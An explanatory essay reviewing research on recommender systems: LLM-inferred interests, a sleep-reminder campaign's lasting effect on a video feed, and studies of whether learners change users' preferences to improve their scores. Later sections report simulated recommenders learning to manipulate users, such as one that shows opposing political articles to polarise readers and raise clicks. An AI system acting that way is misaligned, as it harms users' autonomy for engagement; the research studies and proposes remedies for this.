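Recommendation systems can fail to show users matching content even when users state their interests directly. Instagram lets users type in an interest, and *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a matching video arrived the same day. Removing a ranking boost lowered this rate by 8.7 percentage points. Also removing reserved places near the top lowered it by another 11.1 points, and then removing a dedicated search for candidates lowered it by another 13.7. Ranking was therefore only part of the problem, since the ordinary system often failed to find suitable videos to rank.

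In the same study, people liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their stated interests, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but spent 10% less time on each. A ranker that mostly optimises for viewing time might therefore hold back even what users ask for.

A new interest may need special help only at first. In *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, Yong, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to infer new interests from the searches, age and gender of people on the Chinese shopping app Dewu. They built a special retrieval model because an ordinary one, trained on clicks, cannot represent an interest with no clicks. The share of clicks on categories missing from a user's last 200 clicks rose by 4.85%. New categories also made up 16.17% of the output of Dewu's other recommendation channels for these users, compared with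 14.24% in the control group. The team attributes this difference to the ordinary recommenders learning from the first clicks, which would mean the feedback loop was spreading the new interest.

### Which limits remain

All of these Google systems can suggest a topic that does not appear in a user's own log. They still need something in the log to start from, and a person with too little watch history gets no persona. The catalogue is a firmer limit, because the recommender can return only videos that creators have uploaded, even when the language model describes an interest in videos that nobody has made.

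The language model's own training data may lead it to favour well-known interests over obscure ones. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models judge how popular something is largely by how often it appears in the text they learned from. Consistent with this, *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) reports that profiles written by a language model led to recommendations that were slightly more varied than those based on a simpler summary of each user's history, but scored 18–20% lower on a measure of novelty that favours less popular items.

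A language model can also start a feedback loop. *EchoTrace* (2026) followed a recommender through repeated rounds in which items suggested by a language model entered users' histories. For 86–92% of users, the past item that most influenced the next recommendation was one the language model had suggested.

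## A sleep-reminder campaign that taught a video feed new preferences

Engineers designed the recommenders described so far to explore, but a feed can also gain data on neglected content when a platform changes what it shows for another reason. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a case on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Users in the campaign group spent more time on the app, especially late at night, and the increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended. The researchers attribute this to the campaign revealing tastes that the recommender had been missing.

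### One boosted video per person

Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded reminders of under 30 seconds, telling viewers as a friend would that it was late and time to sleep. The format is still in use. The Chinese drama app Hongguo has added 10- to 20-second reminders to its feed, with familiar characters in place of celebrities (Zhang Nan, 2026, *剧中角色“喊你休息”，短剧上线防沉迷提醒视频*).

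The platform's feed scores videos much as X's does, by weighting predicted reactions, and sends each user the top 10 to 20 at a time. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant to the score of every reminder video for users in the treatment group, which made a reminder more likely, but not certain, to appear. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared, so each user saw at most one boosted reminder during the campaign.

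The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the boost and left the rest on the ordinary feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half from each group, and followed them for eight more weeks. Among the treated users, 18.48% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of the controls, whose feeds sometimes ranked a reminder highly without the boost.

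About a third of the sample (68,520 people) never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, so the boost could not have affected them. As expected, treated and control users in this group saw reminders at almost the same rate and spent about the same time on the app.

### Everyone assigned, or only those reached?

Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. These figures are averages over everyone assigned to the boost, most of whom never saw a reminder. To estimate the effect on the people who saw one because of the boost, the researchers in effect divide by the difference in exposure, which is 18.48% − 2.26% = 16.22%:

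14.75% / 0.1622 ≈ 91%

2.18% / 0.1622 ≈ 13.4%

Their published figures are slightly higher because they use a baseline in which nobody sees a reminder.

| Outcome during the campaign | Effect per person assigned | Effect per person reached |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Live-stream viewing | No significant change | No significant change |

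The conversion assumes that being in the treatment group made a difference only through the reminder. That is reasonable here because the boost changed nothing else in the feed until a reminder appeared.

The 92.85% figure compares the increase in late-night use among the people reached with the average late-night use of the whole sample, including the third who were never on the app at night. It therefore does not mean that the people reached nearly doubled their own late-night use. The increase is about 60% of the average among people who did use the app at night. Frequent late-night users also had more chances to receive a reminder, so the increase relative to the recipients' own habits was probably even smaller.

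A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so 2.18% of total use is a little over two minutes a day per person assigned, and 13.51% is between 14 and 15 minutes a day per person reached.

In a week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8% higher during the campaign, 6.9% higher a week later and 3.6% higher in the eighth week afterwards. Total use was 2.1% higher during the campaign and 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, after which the difference was no longer detectable. The late-night effect is clear in every week, but the later effect on total use misses the usual 5% threshold for significance in three of those six weeks.

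The weekly analysis also gives a better estimate of how precise the results are. The daily analysis behind the table treats each person's eight days as independent observations, but someone who watches a lot on Monday will probably watch a lot on Tuesday. The weekly analysis uses one observation per person, and its 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1.2% to 2.9% for total use and 12% to 16% for late-night use. The late-night result is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

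### Forced exploration and the inaction zone

The proposed mechanism starts with a recommender that underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos. It shows few of them, so it collects few reactions that could correct the mistake. Luo and colleagues then assume that changing the recommendation policy takes resources, for example for retraining, and that the platform leaves the policy alone unless the evidence suggests a large enough error. They call the range of evidence too weak to trigger a change the "inaction zone".

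The boost shows this user a celebrity video, and the user watches it. This is forced exploration, because an outside intervention makes the system show something its own policy would have left out. The user's reaction enters the training data and moves the system's estimate out of the inaction zone. The platform then adopts a policy of showing more celebrity content and related material, and keeps that policy after the boost ends.

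In the researchers' model, the system revises its estimate of the user's preference as follows:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of evidence. The policy changes only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold.

Suppose a user's ideal feed would be 30% celebrity videos, but the system estimates 10% and supplies 10%. It changes the feed only when its estimate differs from the current share by more than 5 percentage points. If routine reactions carry a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises to 12% and the feed stays at 10%. If the campaign raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate rises to 20% and the system increases the share of celebrity videos to 20%. The user now gets a better feed and watches more, even without further reminders.

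Nobody observed this threshold on the real platform, and Luo and colleagues warn against reading it as an actual setting in the platform's software. They say the platform updates its models in batches. Other systems update very often. *Ensure Timeliness and Accuracy* (2024) reports that the Chinese video app Kuaishou moved its live-stream recommender from hourly data to five-minute data. Even a system that updates constantly could neglect a taste for a long time, because its estimate of that taste would change very little while evidence was scarce. The mechanism therefore depends on scarce evidence but may not require an inaction zone.

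### Which videos gained and lost

If the platform's policy changed, the mix of videos in people's feeds should have changed too. Luo and colleagues compared the groups across 38 categories. The table shows some of the largest changes and also includes celebrity entertainment.

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Relative change during campaign | Relative change in the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
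| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.20% | +1.34% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

These relative changes are small in absolute terms. During the campaign, celebrity videos rose from 203 to 206 in every 10,000 recommendations, and game videos rose from 392 to 407.

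Games gained much more than celebrity content, which is hard to explain under the theory. The researchers argue that the system learned about a cluster of related tastes. They found that categories gained more if they had appeared more often, before the campaign, in the feeds of people with a strong taste for celebrity content. But music and dance lost share, and film and television hardly changed, even though most of the celebrities were actors and singers.

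The mix could also have changed without any new policy. The feed takes the time of day into account, and each category's reported share covers the whole day. If late-night feeds normally contain more games and fewer books, people who stay up later will see more games. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because if daytime viewing stayed the same, games would have to make up about 11% of the extra viewing during the campaign and over 20% of it afterwards to produce the changes in the table. Comparing the feeds hour by hour would show whether the policy also changed.

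Some of the differences may also have existed before the campaign. The researchers checked that the groups started out alike in demographics and viewing time, but they published no such check for video categories. Several of the gaps, such as those for games and books, were almost the same size during the campaign and afterwards, as we would expect if they already existed. Comparing category shares in the week before the campaign would be a simple way to check. The significance tests for categories also treat repeated days from the same person as independent, which makes chance differences look more meaningful than they are.

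Luo and colleagues used that week's data to sort users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting. They expected the largest changes in the middle, reasoning that the system had already learned the tastes of users at the top and that there was good reason to show little celebrity content to those at the bottom. During the campaign, the celebrity share rose by 1.71% in the middle group, 1.13% in the group above it and 0.62% in each of the two lowest groups, and stayed flat in the highest.

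This fits the prediction, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. A larger change among the people who got the least celebrity content could also have fit the theory, because the system might have underestimated their interest the most.

### Can one showing do this much?

The effect on total use is very large by industry standards. Kuaishou also has about 400 million daily users, and *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a gain of about 0.1% in watch time there as satisfactory. The paper's new retrieval model raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41%, which made it one of Kuaishou's most significant retrieval experiments of the year. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a better method of choosing between whole lists of videos raised time on the app by 0.35%. The sleep campaign produced a gain several times as large with one extra video for about one in six treated users.

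Changes to far more of the feed can have smaller effects. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues stopped a large video platform from recommending a set of very popular creators to some of its users, and those users' watch time fell by 1.34%.

Luo and colleagues point out that the boost changed at most one in 400 of a treated user's daily recommendations. It worked only once per person, so over the eight-day campaign it changed at most one in 3,200.

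The system probably also had enough evidence about celebrity videos in general. The average control user received about eight a day, and even the group with the least celebrity content got about three, so one more in eight days would add little. The system may have lacked evidence about something narrower, such as whether a person who is up at 2 a.m. will watch a celebrity speak directly to the camera.

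The platform had far more evidence in total. If a tenth of its 400 million daily users were in the treatment group, the boost caused about 6.5 million extra showings, enough for the shared parts of the model to learn a great deal. But the same model produced the control group's recommendations, so anything those shared parts learned would have changed the control group's feeds too. The gap between the groups must therefore come from something specific to the treated users.

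The reminder most plausibly had its effect through a chain reaction. Someone watches it, the next batch of videos changes slightly, their reactions to that batch change the one after it, and so on through 400 videos a day. But any unusual video could start such a chain, and it is unclear why this one would have had so much more effect than the hundreds of others people saw. Random assignment gives good reason to believe that the campaign increased late-night use, but the size of the increase is a reason to doubt that a hidden taste for celebrity videos fully explains it.

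### Novelty, persuasion, habit and spillover

Novelty is the easiest alternative explanation to dismiss. People may well have been curious about an unusual video, but a clip of under 30 seconds cannot fill 14 minutes a day, and their curiosity would probably not last eight weeks.

The campaign was supposed to persuade people to use the app less late at night, but ordinary reminders seem to persuade few people. TikTok's time-limit prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to a complaint by Kentucky reported in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The campaign's celebrities may have persuaded some viewers. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2.4% lower in the treatment group, though this result is only marginally significant.

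The reminders could also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the feed offered from what people did with it:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people played

The share of offered videos that people played rose in almost every category, and the rise was not significantly related to how closely a category was linked to celebrity content. This counts against the explanation that the campaign acted as an advertisement for the celebrities, which should have raised the share mainly for celebrity and related videos. The researchers take this as a sign that the feed had become better at choosing videos within each category.

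It is harder to rule out that the campaign worked as an advertisement for the app as a whole. The researchers argue that people who had grown fonder of the platform would also have watched more live streams, which a separate system recommends, and that live-stream viewing did not rise. But the weekly data are too imprecise to support this argument, because they are compatible with a rise of up to about 3% in live-stream viewing during the campaign, which is more than the rise in total use.

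Habit is the most serious rival explanation. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital addiction*, 2026) found that people who were paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended. The Hamilton Project reports a sample of roughly 2,000 American adults and a payment period of three weeks. A few late nights might likewise make further late nights more likely, whatever the feed then shows. Luo and colleagues object that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than change the mix of categories. The objection is fair if the category changes are real, but both processes could have operated together. An effect that halves within a week and then fades slowly is what one would expect from a habit wearing off.

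Spillover between the groups cannot easily explain the result. A model that learns from both groups makes them more alike, as in A/B tests of exploration, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the spillover to be limited because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and each person's recommendations depend mainly on their own history.

### A taste found or a taste formed

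Luo and colleagues call the process preference discovery. Their model assumes that each user's preference stays fixed, so within the model the feed can discover tastes but not create them. The experiment does not establish that preferences stay fixed.

If the mechanism is right, the sleep reminder probably revealed a taste for celebrities that interested viewers already had, since one short video could hardly create it. It is less clear whether they already liked games and anime. If the feed then showed more of both for eight weeks, people could have come to like them through watching them.

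How the effect faded does not settle the question. The extra share of celebrity content shrank by more than half after the campaign, and total use eventually returned to the control group's level. If the system had discovered a person's taste, the extra viewing should have lasted as long as the taste did. But the system might have discovered the same tastes in the control group in the meantime, which would also have closed the gap.

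The platform already had an unexposed comparison group, so it could have run a direct test at the end of the eight weeks by showing both groups the same random selection of celebrity and game videos and checking whether the treatment group watched more. The published viewing rates can't replace this test, because each group was reacting to videos that its own feed had chosen. In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users played a slightly larger share of the celebrity videos they were offered (a relative increase of 0.84%), but either a stronger taste for them or a better selection of videos could explain that.

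## Tests of whether a learner will change its users to improve its score

A recommender might come to change people's tastes because doing so raises its score, even if, like the feed in the sleep campaign, it was never trained to do so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in the forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he writes that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) suggests that people in an emotional state may also be more predictable.

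Suppose a user wants sport on half of all days and music on the other half, and the feed cannot predict which the user will want on a given day. Whatever it shows, it is right 50% of the time. If the user comes to want sport on nine days out of ten, a feed that always shows sport is right 90% of the time, although its model of the user is no better.

This shows that changing users can improve a learner's score, but not that a learner would find the strategy. Networks like X's only forecast a user's next reactions, and their training doesn't reward a recommendation for making later forecasts easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built some very simple tests to find out when a learner would discover the strategy anyway (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020).

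### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. A feed can cause it by changing what its users want or which people use it. For example, people with unusual tastes may get poor recommendations and leave. The shift may be welcome, as when an effective collision warning reduces the number of near misses in its own data.

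Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, a news feed might score better if hard-to-predict readers left. That incentive stays hidden if training optimises only for the next click, but a new training method could reveal it even if the feed is scored in the same way. The feed might still not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive those readers away.

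### A prediction problem in which influence pays

In the simplest test, which has no users, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at each step, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. B has a variance of 1. A has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for B was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly 0. In a feed, A would be a user's unpredictable behaviour, and a high prediction for B would be a recommendation that makes the user more predictable next time.

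If the learner predicts 0 for A and p for B, its expected loss is

1 + p² + (σ² or 0, depending on the previous prediction)

Raising p from 0 to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss now and reduces the loss at the next step by σ², so influence lowers the total loss if σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 2, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 for B has an average loss of 1.25.

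Ordinary gradient training does not use this opportunity. The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is 2p, so the average update moves p towards 0. The reduction in loss on A comes one step later, when A's lower variance enters training as part of the data, so the gradient leaves out the earlier prediction's effect on it.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among whole learners. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, it scores the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A few learners will predict above 0.5 for B by chance. These learners tend to have lower losses at the end of the interval, so the outer loop copies them, along with their high predictions.

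Learners almost never showed the influencing behaviour without the outer loop, but large populations with the loop often did. The behaviour was more common when intervals were shorter, because selection happened more often, and when populations were larger, because they contained more outliers.

### What repeated retraining settles on

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of why a learner that only retrains misses the opportunity to improve its score by changing its users. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that its own use would produce.

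In the test with A and B, the stable model predicts 0 for both. If engineers deployed a model that predicted 0.51 for B, A would become perfectly predictable, but B would still average 0 in the new data. Retraining would move the prediction for B back to 0, and A's variance would return. When σ² is greater than 0.25, the optimal model predicts just above 0.5 for B.

In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model collects never contradict it. They distinguish learning, which is fitting current data better, from steering, which is changing the data to make prediction easier. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) finds that most algorithmic remedies aim for either a stable model or an optimal one.

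Influence can also be gradual, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues to a video feed. Suppose a user clicks on a favoured kind of video 70% of the time if the model predicts 50%, and the click rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point added to the prediction. (The opposite holds for a kind the user dislikes.) A model that predicts 70% produces a click rate of 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, which produces 74.8%, and with further retraining the prediction and the click rate converge at 75%. The model with the lowest average squared error predicts about 83%, although the user then clicks only 77% of the time. The higher prediction makes the user slightly more predictable, which lowers the error from 0.188 to 0.183.

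Retraining therefore does not exploit its influence on this user, but it raises the click rate from 70% to 75% as a side effect. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly and smoothly to the model and the loss is well behaved. Their result does not cover the test with A and B because A's variance changes abruptly when a prediction crosses 0.5.

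Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more reassuring account of retraining when influence is strong. In one example, the time people spend watching a video depends on its quality and on the platform's own prediction, since the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently:

expected watch time = α × quality + β × predicted watch time

If engineers penalise large predictions with a strength of δ, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining effect of the first model by β/(1 + δ). When β = 1.5, that effect grows without limit if there is no penalty, but shrinks by a quarter each round if δ = 1. In the second case, less than 6% is left after ten rounds, and the predictions end up proportional to quality.

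This result assumes that every video keeps some chance of being shown, so it does not apply to a taste, such as woodworking, that the feed never tests. The ranking can also be wrong if some videos' audiences are easier to influence than others. Suppose quality alone would earn one video 10 minutes and another 8, but β is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Without a penalty, retraining settles on predictions of 10 and 16 minutes. Both predictions are accurate, but the lower-quality video ranks first.

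### A learner that plays against its past self

The second test used reinforcement learning and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner's opponent is its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like showing a user something that gets fewer clicks today but makes them easier to satisfy tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so a learner passed the test if it defected.

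REINFORCE, the method behind YouTube's recommender, passed the test when used alone. With population-based training, however, large populations often learned to cooperate, even when selection took place after every step. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it starts from a better position. Selection can therefore favour cooperators without taking future rewards into account. With a different outer loop, which adjusted learners to increase their total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

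Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, can fail the test without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues found that it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although they had set it to ignore future rewards. Because the learner usually repeats its last action, its estimates mostly reflect the rewards for cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. If it starts to prefer defecting, a run of −0.5 rewards soon lowers its estimate for defection again. These failures occurred only when the learner started with its previous choice set to cooperation and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

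These learners were all meant to be myopic. A recommender with a long-term reward can learn to influence users directly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the incentive to do so formally, and *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies it with simulated users.

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts a lower reward at one step, the later benefit goes to whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favours accepting the lower reward. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners in the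 second test still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning passed every time with context swapping.

### The news-recommendation simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step, a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which type of article they will click, and the site shows a top article based on that prediction. The reader then becomes more interested in that type of article. They also become more likely to return, especially if they already liked that type. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and each learner had its own copy of the readership. In one condition, population-based training copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

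Selection made the learners accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience. Selection increased the shift only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, it caused less shift than ordinary training. The general pattern also depended on loyalty changing faster than interests.

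The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment can show only whether selection increases it. There is also a less worrying explanation for the increase. An accurate learner repeatedly shows each type of reader the same favourite topic, which strengthens that interest even if the learner isn't rewarded for doing so. The researchers compared learners at equal accuracy to address this, but accuracy is partly a result of the drift, because readers with narrower interests are easier to predict.

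Context swapping did not work here. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reports a later replication with 100 random seeds, in which swapping initially reduced the drift in readers' interests by slowing learning. But training on a wider variety of readers eventually made the learners more accurate, and by the end interests had drifted further than without swapping.

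Farquhar and colleagues tried changing the score used for selection instead. One version scored each learner as if readers still had their original interests, so changing those interests didn't help a learner get selected. The other two estimated how interests would have developed under random recommendations or a simple rule. All three reduced the drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. This is better evidence that selection had been rewarding learners for changing readers' interests, because the researchers changed only the selection score and accuracy stayed similar.

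Readers' tastes still drifted somewhat. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because these readers come to like whatever they see. A system can therefore still change people's tastes after the incentive to do so is removed.

The remedy would also be harder to apply on a real platform, which can only estimate a user's original tastes. *Agent Incentives* warns that the estimate must predict what the original user would click, without including the effects of later recommendations. If the platform keeps retraining its user model on new clicks, changes in how people react to recommendations will affect the score again, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes.

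### What this implies for A/B tests

None of these experiments involved an A/B test, so the implications for companies are an inference. A team that runs an A/B test for several weeks and launches the version with the most engagement is running an outer loop. Each version may have been trained only to predict the next click, but the team selects among whole models after they have had time to change their users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly suggests that retraining and tuning might push systems towards manipulative strategies that increase profits. The theory of performative prediction also lends some support to the inference. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that engineers can observe a model's effect on its data only by deploying it, and an A/B test compares deployed models.

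The pressure on products to change their users is probably much weaker than in the simulations. Population-based training revealed the incentive in large populations with frequent selection, whereas a product team may compare a handful of versions over several weeks. Engineers also design those versions, so a harmful strategy is less likely to appear through random variation alone. Small advantages could still add up over many years of tests. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that companies choose by A/B test.

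Short tests miss tastes that build slowly, but companies increasingly optimise for later behaviour. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a one-week test that measured results over the following 60 days. A personalised long-term policy raised median listening by more than 80% among the users it affected. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest A/B tested new long-term rewards for their effects on engagement and retention before deploying them. One of those rewards encourages people to adopt uses beyond their established interests. Neither result shows that a system changed anyone's preferences, since better matching to existing preferences could also explain both.

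A/B tests can also reward a change in who the users are. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that average recommendation quality and the rate at which users leave can give conflicting results during a test, even though better recommendations bring more users in the long run. If a version drives away hard-to-please users, its average quality among those who remain may rise. Teams can guard against this by counting everyone assigned to a version, including those who left.

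Changes in taste are harder to guard against without also hiding the benefits of exploration. A team could copy context swapping by randomly reassigning users to versions every day, so that no version benefits much from the users it has changed. But the benefits of exploration also come later, often through what the system learns about each person, and daily reassignment would spread them across all the versions too. A recommender that was good at discovering people's existing tastes would then look no better than one that did not explore.

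## Simulated users whose preferences shift under a recommender

A platform can record users' clicks but cannot observe their preferences, so it cannot directly check whether a feed has changed those preferences. In a simulation, researchers program the users and know each one's preferences at every step. Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a company could predict, before deploying a new recommender to real people, how it would shift their preferences.

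### Users who adapt to their feed

The model describes a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. Engagement is the product of the two:

engagement = u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

In the experiments, each taste and each item was a list of two numbers forming a vector of length 1, so each was a direction on a circle. Engagement was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It was 1 if the item matched the user's taste exactly, 0 if the vectors were at right angles and −1 if they pointed in opposite directions.

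At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of items, and the user picks one. Users tend to pick items that suit them and that are common in the slate, but their choices are partly random. The slate also changes the user's hidden state, which contains their current taste and their expectations of future feeds. Users expect more of whatever was most common in the last slate, and they drift towards tastes that such a feed would satisfy. When they adopt a new taste, they judge how enjoyable the expected feed is, giving 90% of the weight to their old taste and 10% to the new one.

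The researchers also made some tastes produce more engagement than others. Users with a taste near 270° followed it closely when choosing, while those near 80° chose more randomly. With an evenly mixed slate, the choice rule gives an average engagement of about 0.86 at 270° and 0.45 at 80°. Users started at around 130°, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them to 270°, even though 80° was much closer.

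### Forecasting a policy that nobody has used

A real company would not know its users' tastes or how those tastes change. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, which contained only slates and choices. From a user's history, the network estimates how likely each possible taste is at the next step. A formula that links tastes to choices turns this estimate into a forecast of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until its forecasts fit users' actual choices.

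The researchers had to supply that formula, because many combinations of tastes and choice rules could explain the same clicks. When they supplied a somewhat inaccurate one, the estimates stayed close to the best possible. Worse formulas also predicted users' choices less accurately, so a company could notice the problem.

To forecast the effects of a new policy, the software estimates a user's taste, has the new policy choose a slate and simulates the user's pick. It adds both to the history and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the history may differ from any that the old recommenders produced, so the network has to extrapolate. The same gap in support limited YouTube's off-policy correction. Carroll and colleagues hope that data from many different past policies would cover enough cases.

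### Safe shifts

A company also needs a standard for judging the forecasts. Carroll and colleagues propose a short list of "safe shifts", which are paths of preference change they are willing to trust, and penalise a recommender for departing from them. One is that users keep their initial tastes. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is how tastes would develop under a recommender that shows random slates. Ideally, "natural" would describe how people change when they can see and consider all the available content. Random slates are a practical substitute that takes the choice of content away from the recommender.

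The safety measure is how much a user with the safe taste would have enjoyed the items that the policy led them to pick. Suppose a policy has moved a user from 130° to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°. Engagement is 1. The item scores −0.77 by the user's initial taste and −0.98 by a taste that had drifted to 80° under random slates. These three scores add up to −0.75. If the user had instead moved to 105° and picked an item there, the total would be 2.81.

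The table shows the cumulative scores, which the researchers calculated using the simulation's true rules.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random slates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and pushed users' preferences strongly towards one spot. The myopic recommender also pushed preferences that way, but less strongly, even though it gained nothing from users' later engagement. On the total score, reinforcement learning was 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which was 40% worse than the penalised one.

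The second of these gaps is less informative than the first, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise that total. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving it 8% below that of the myopic recommender.

The researchers then replaced the true rules with the learned network, both for training recommenders and for scoring them. The penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the network greatly overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, giving 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The overestimate probably occurred because the unpenalised recommender led users into histories unlike those in the training data. A company could therefore use such a network to choose the safer of two recommenders, but might approve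 a harmful one if it relied on a minimum score.

### A recommender that provokes its users

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh studied a different route to influence in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender shows each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation has five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

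The simulation has one rule for changing tastes. If a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rises, to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

Suppose each opposing article raises the click rate for the user's own side by a tenth. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing article initially loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it adds 0.04 to the click rate of every left-wing article that follows, so eight of those make up the loss. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

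The recommender learned a strategy of this kind by Q-learning, with almost as much weight on later clicks as on immediate ones. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed mostly centrist articles to centrists, whose tastes it could not change. The same three phases appeared with types of user absent from training.

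Evans and Kasirzadeh distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper with users and one that does. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. Showing a strong-left user a run of right-wing articles fits this definition, because it would only lose clicks if the articles could not change the user's preferences.

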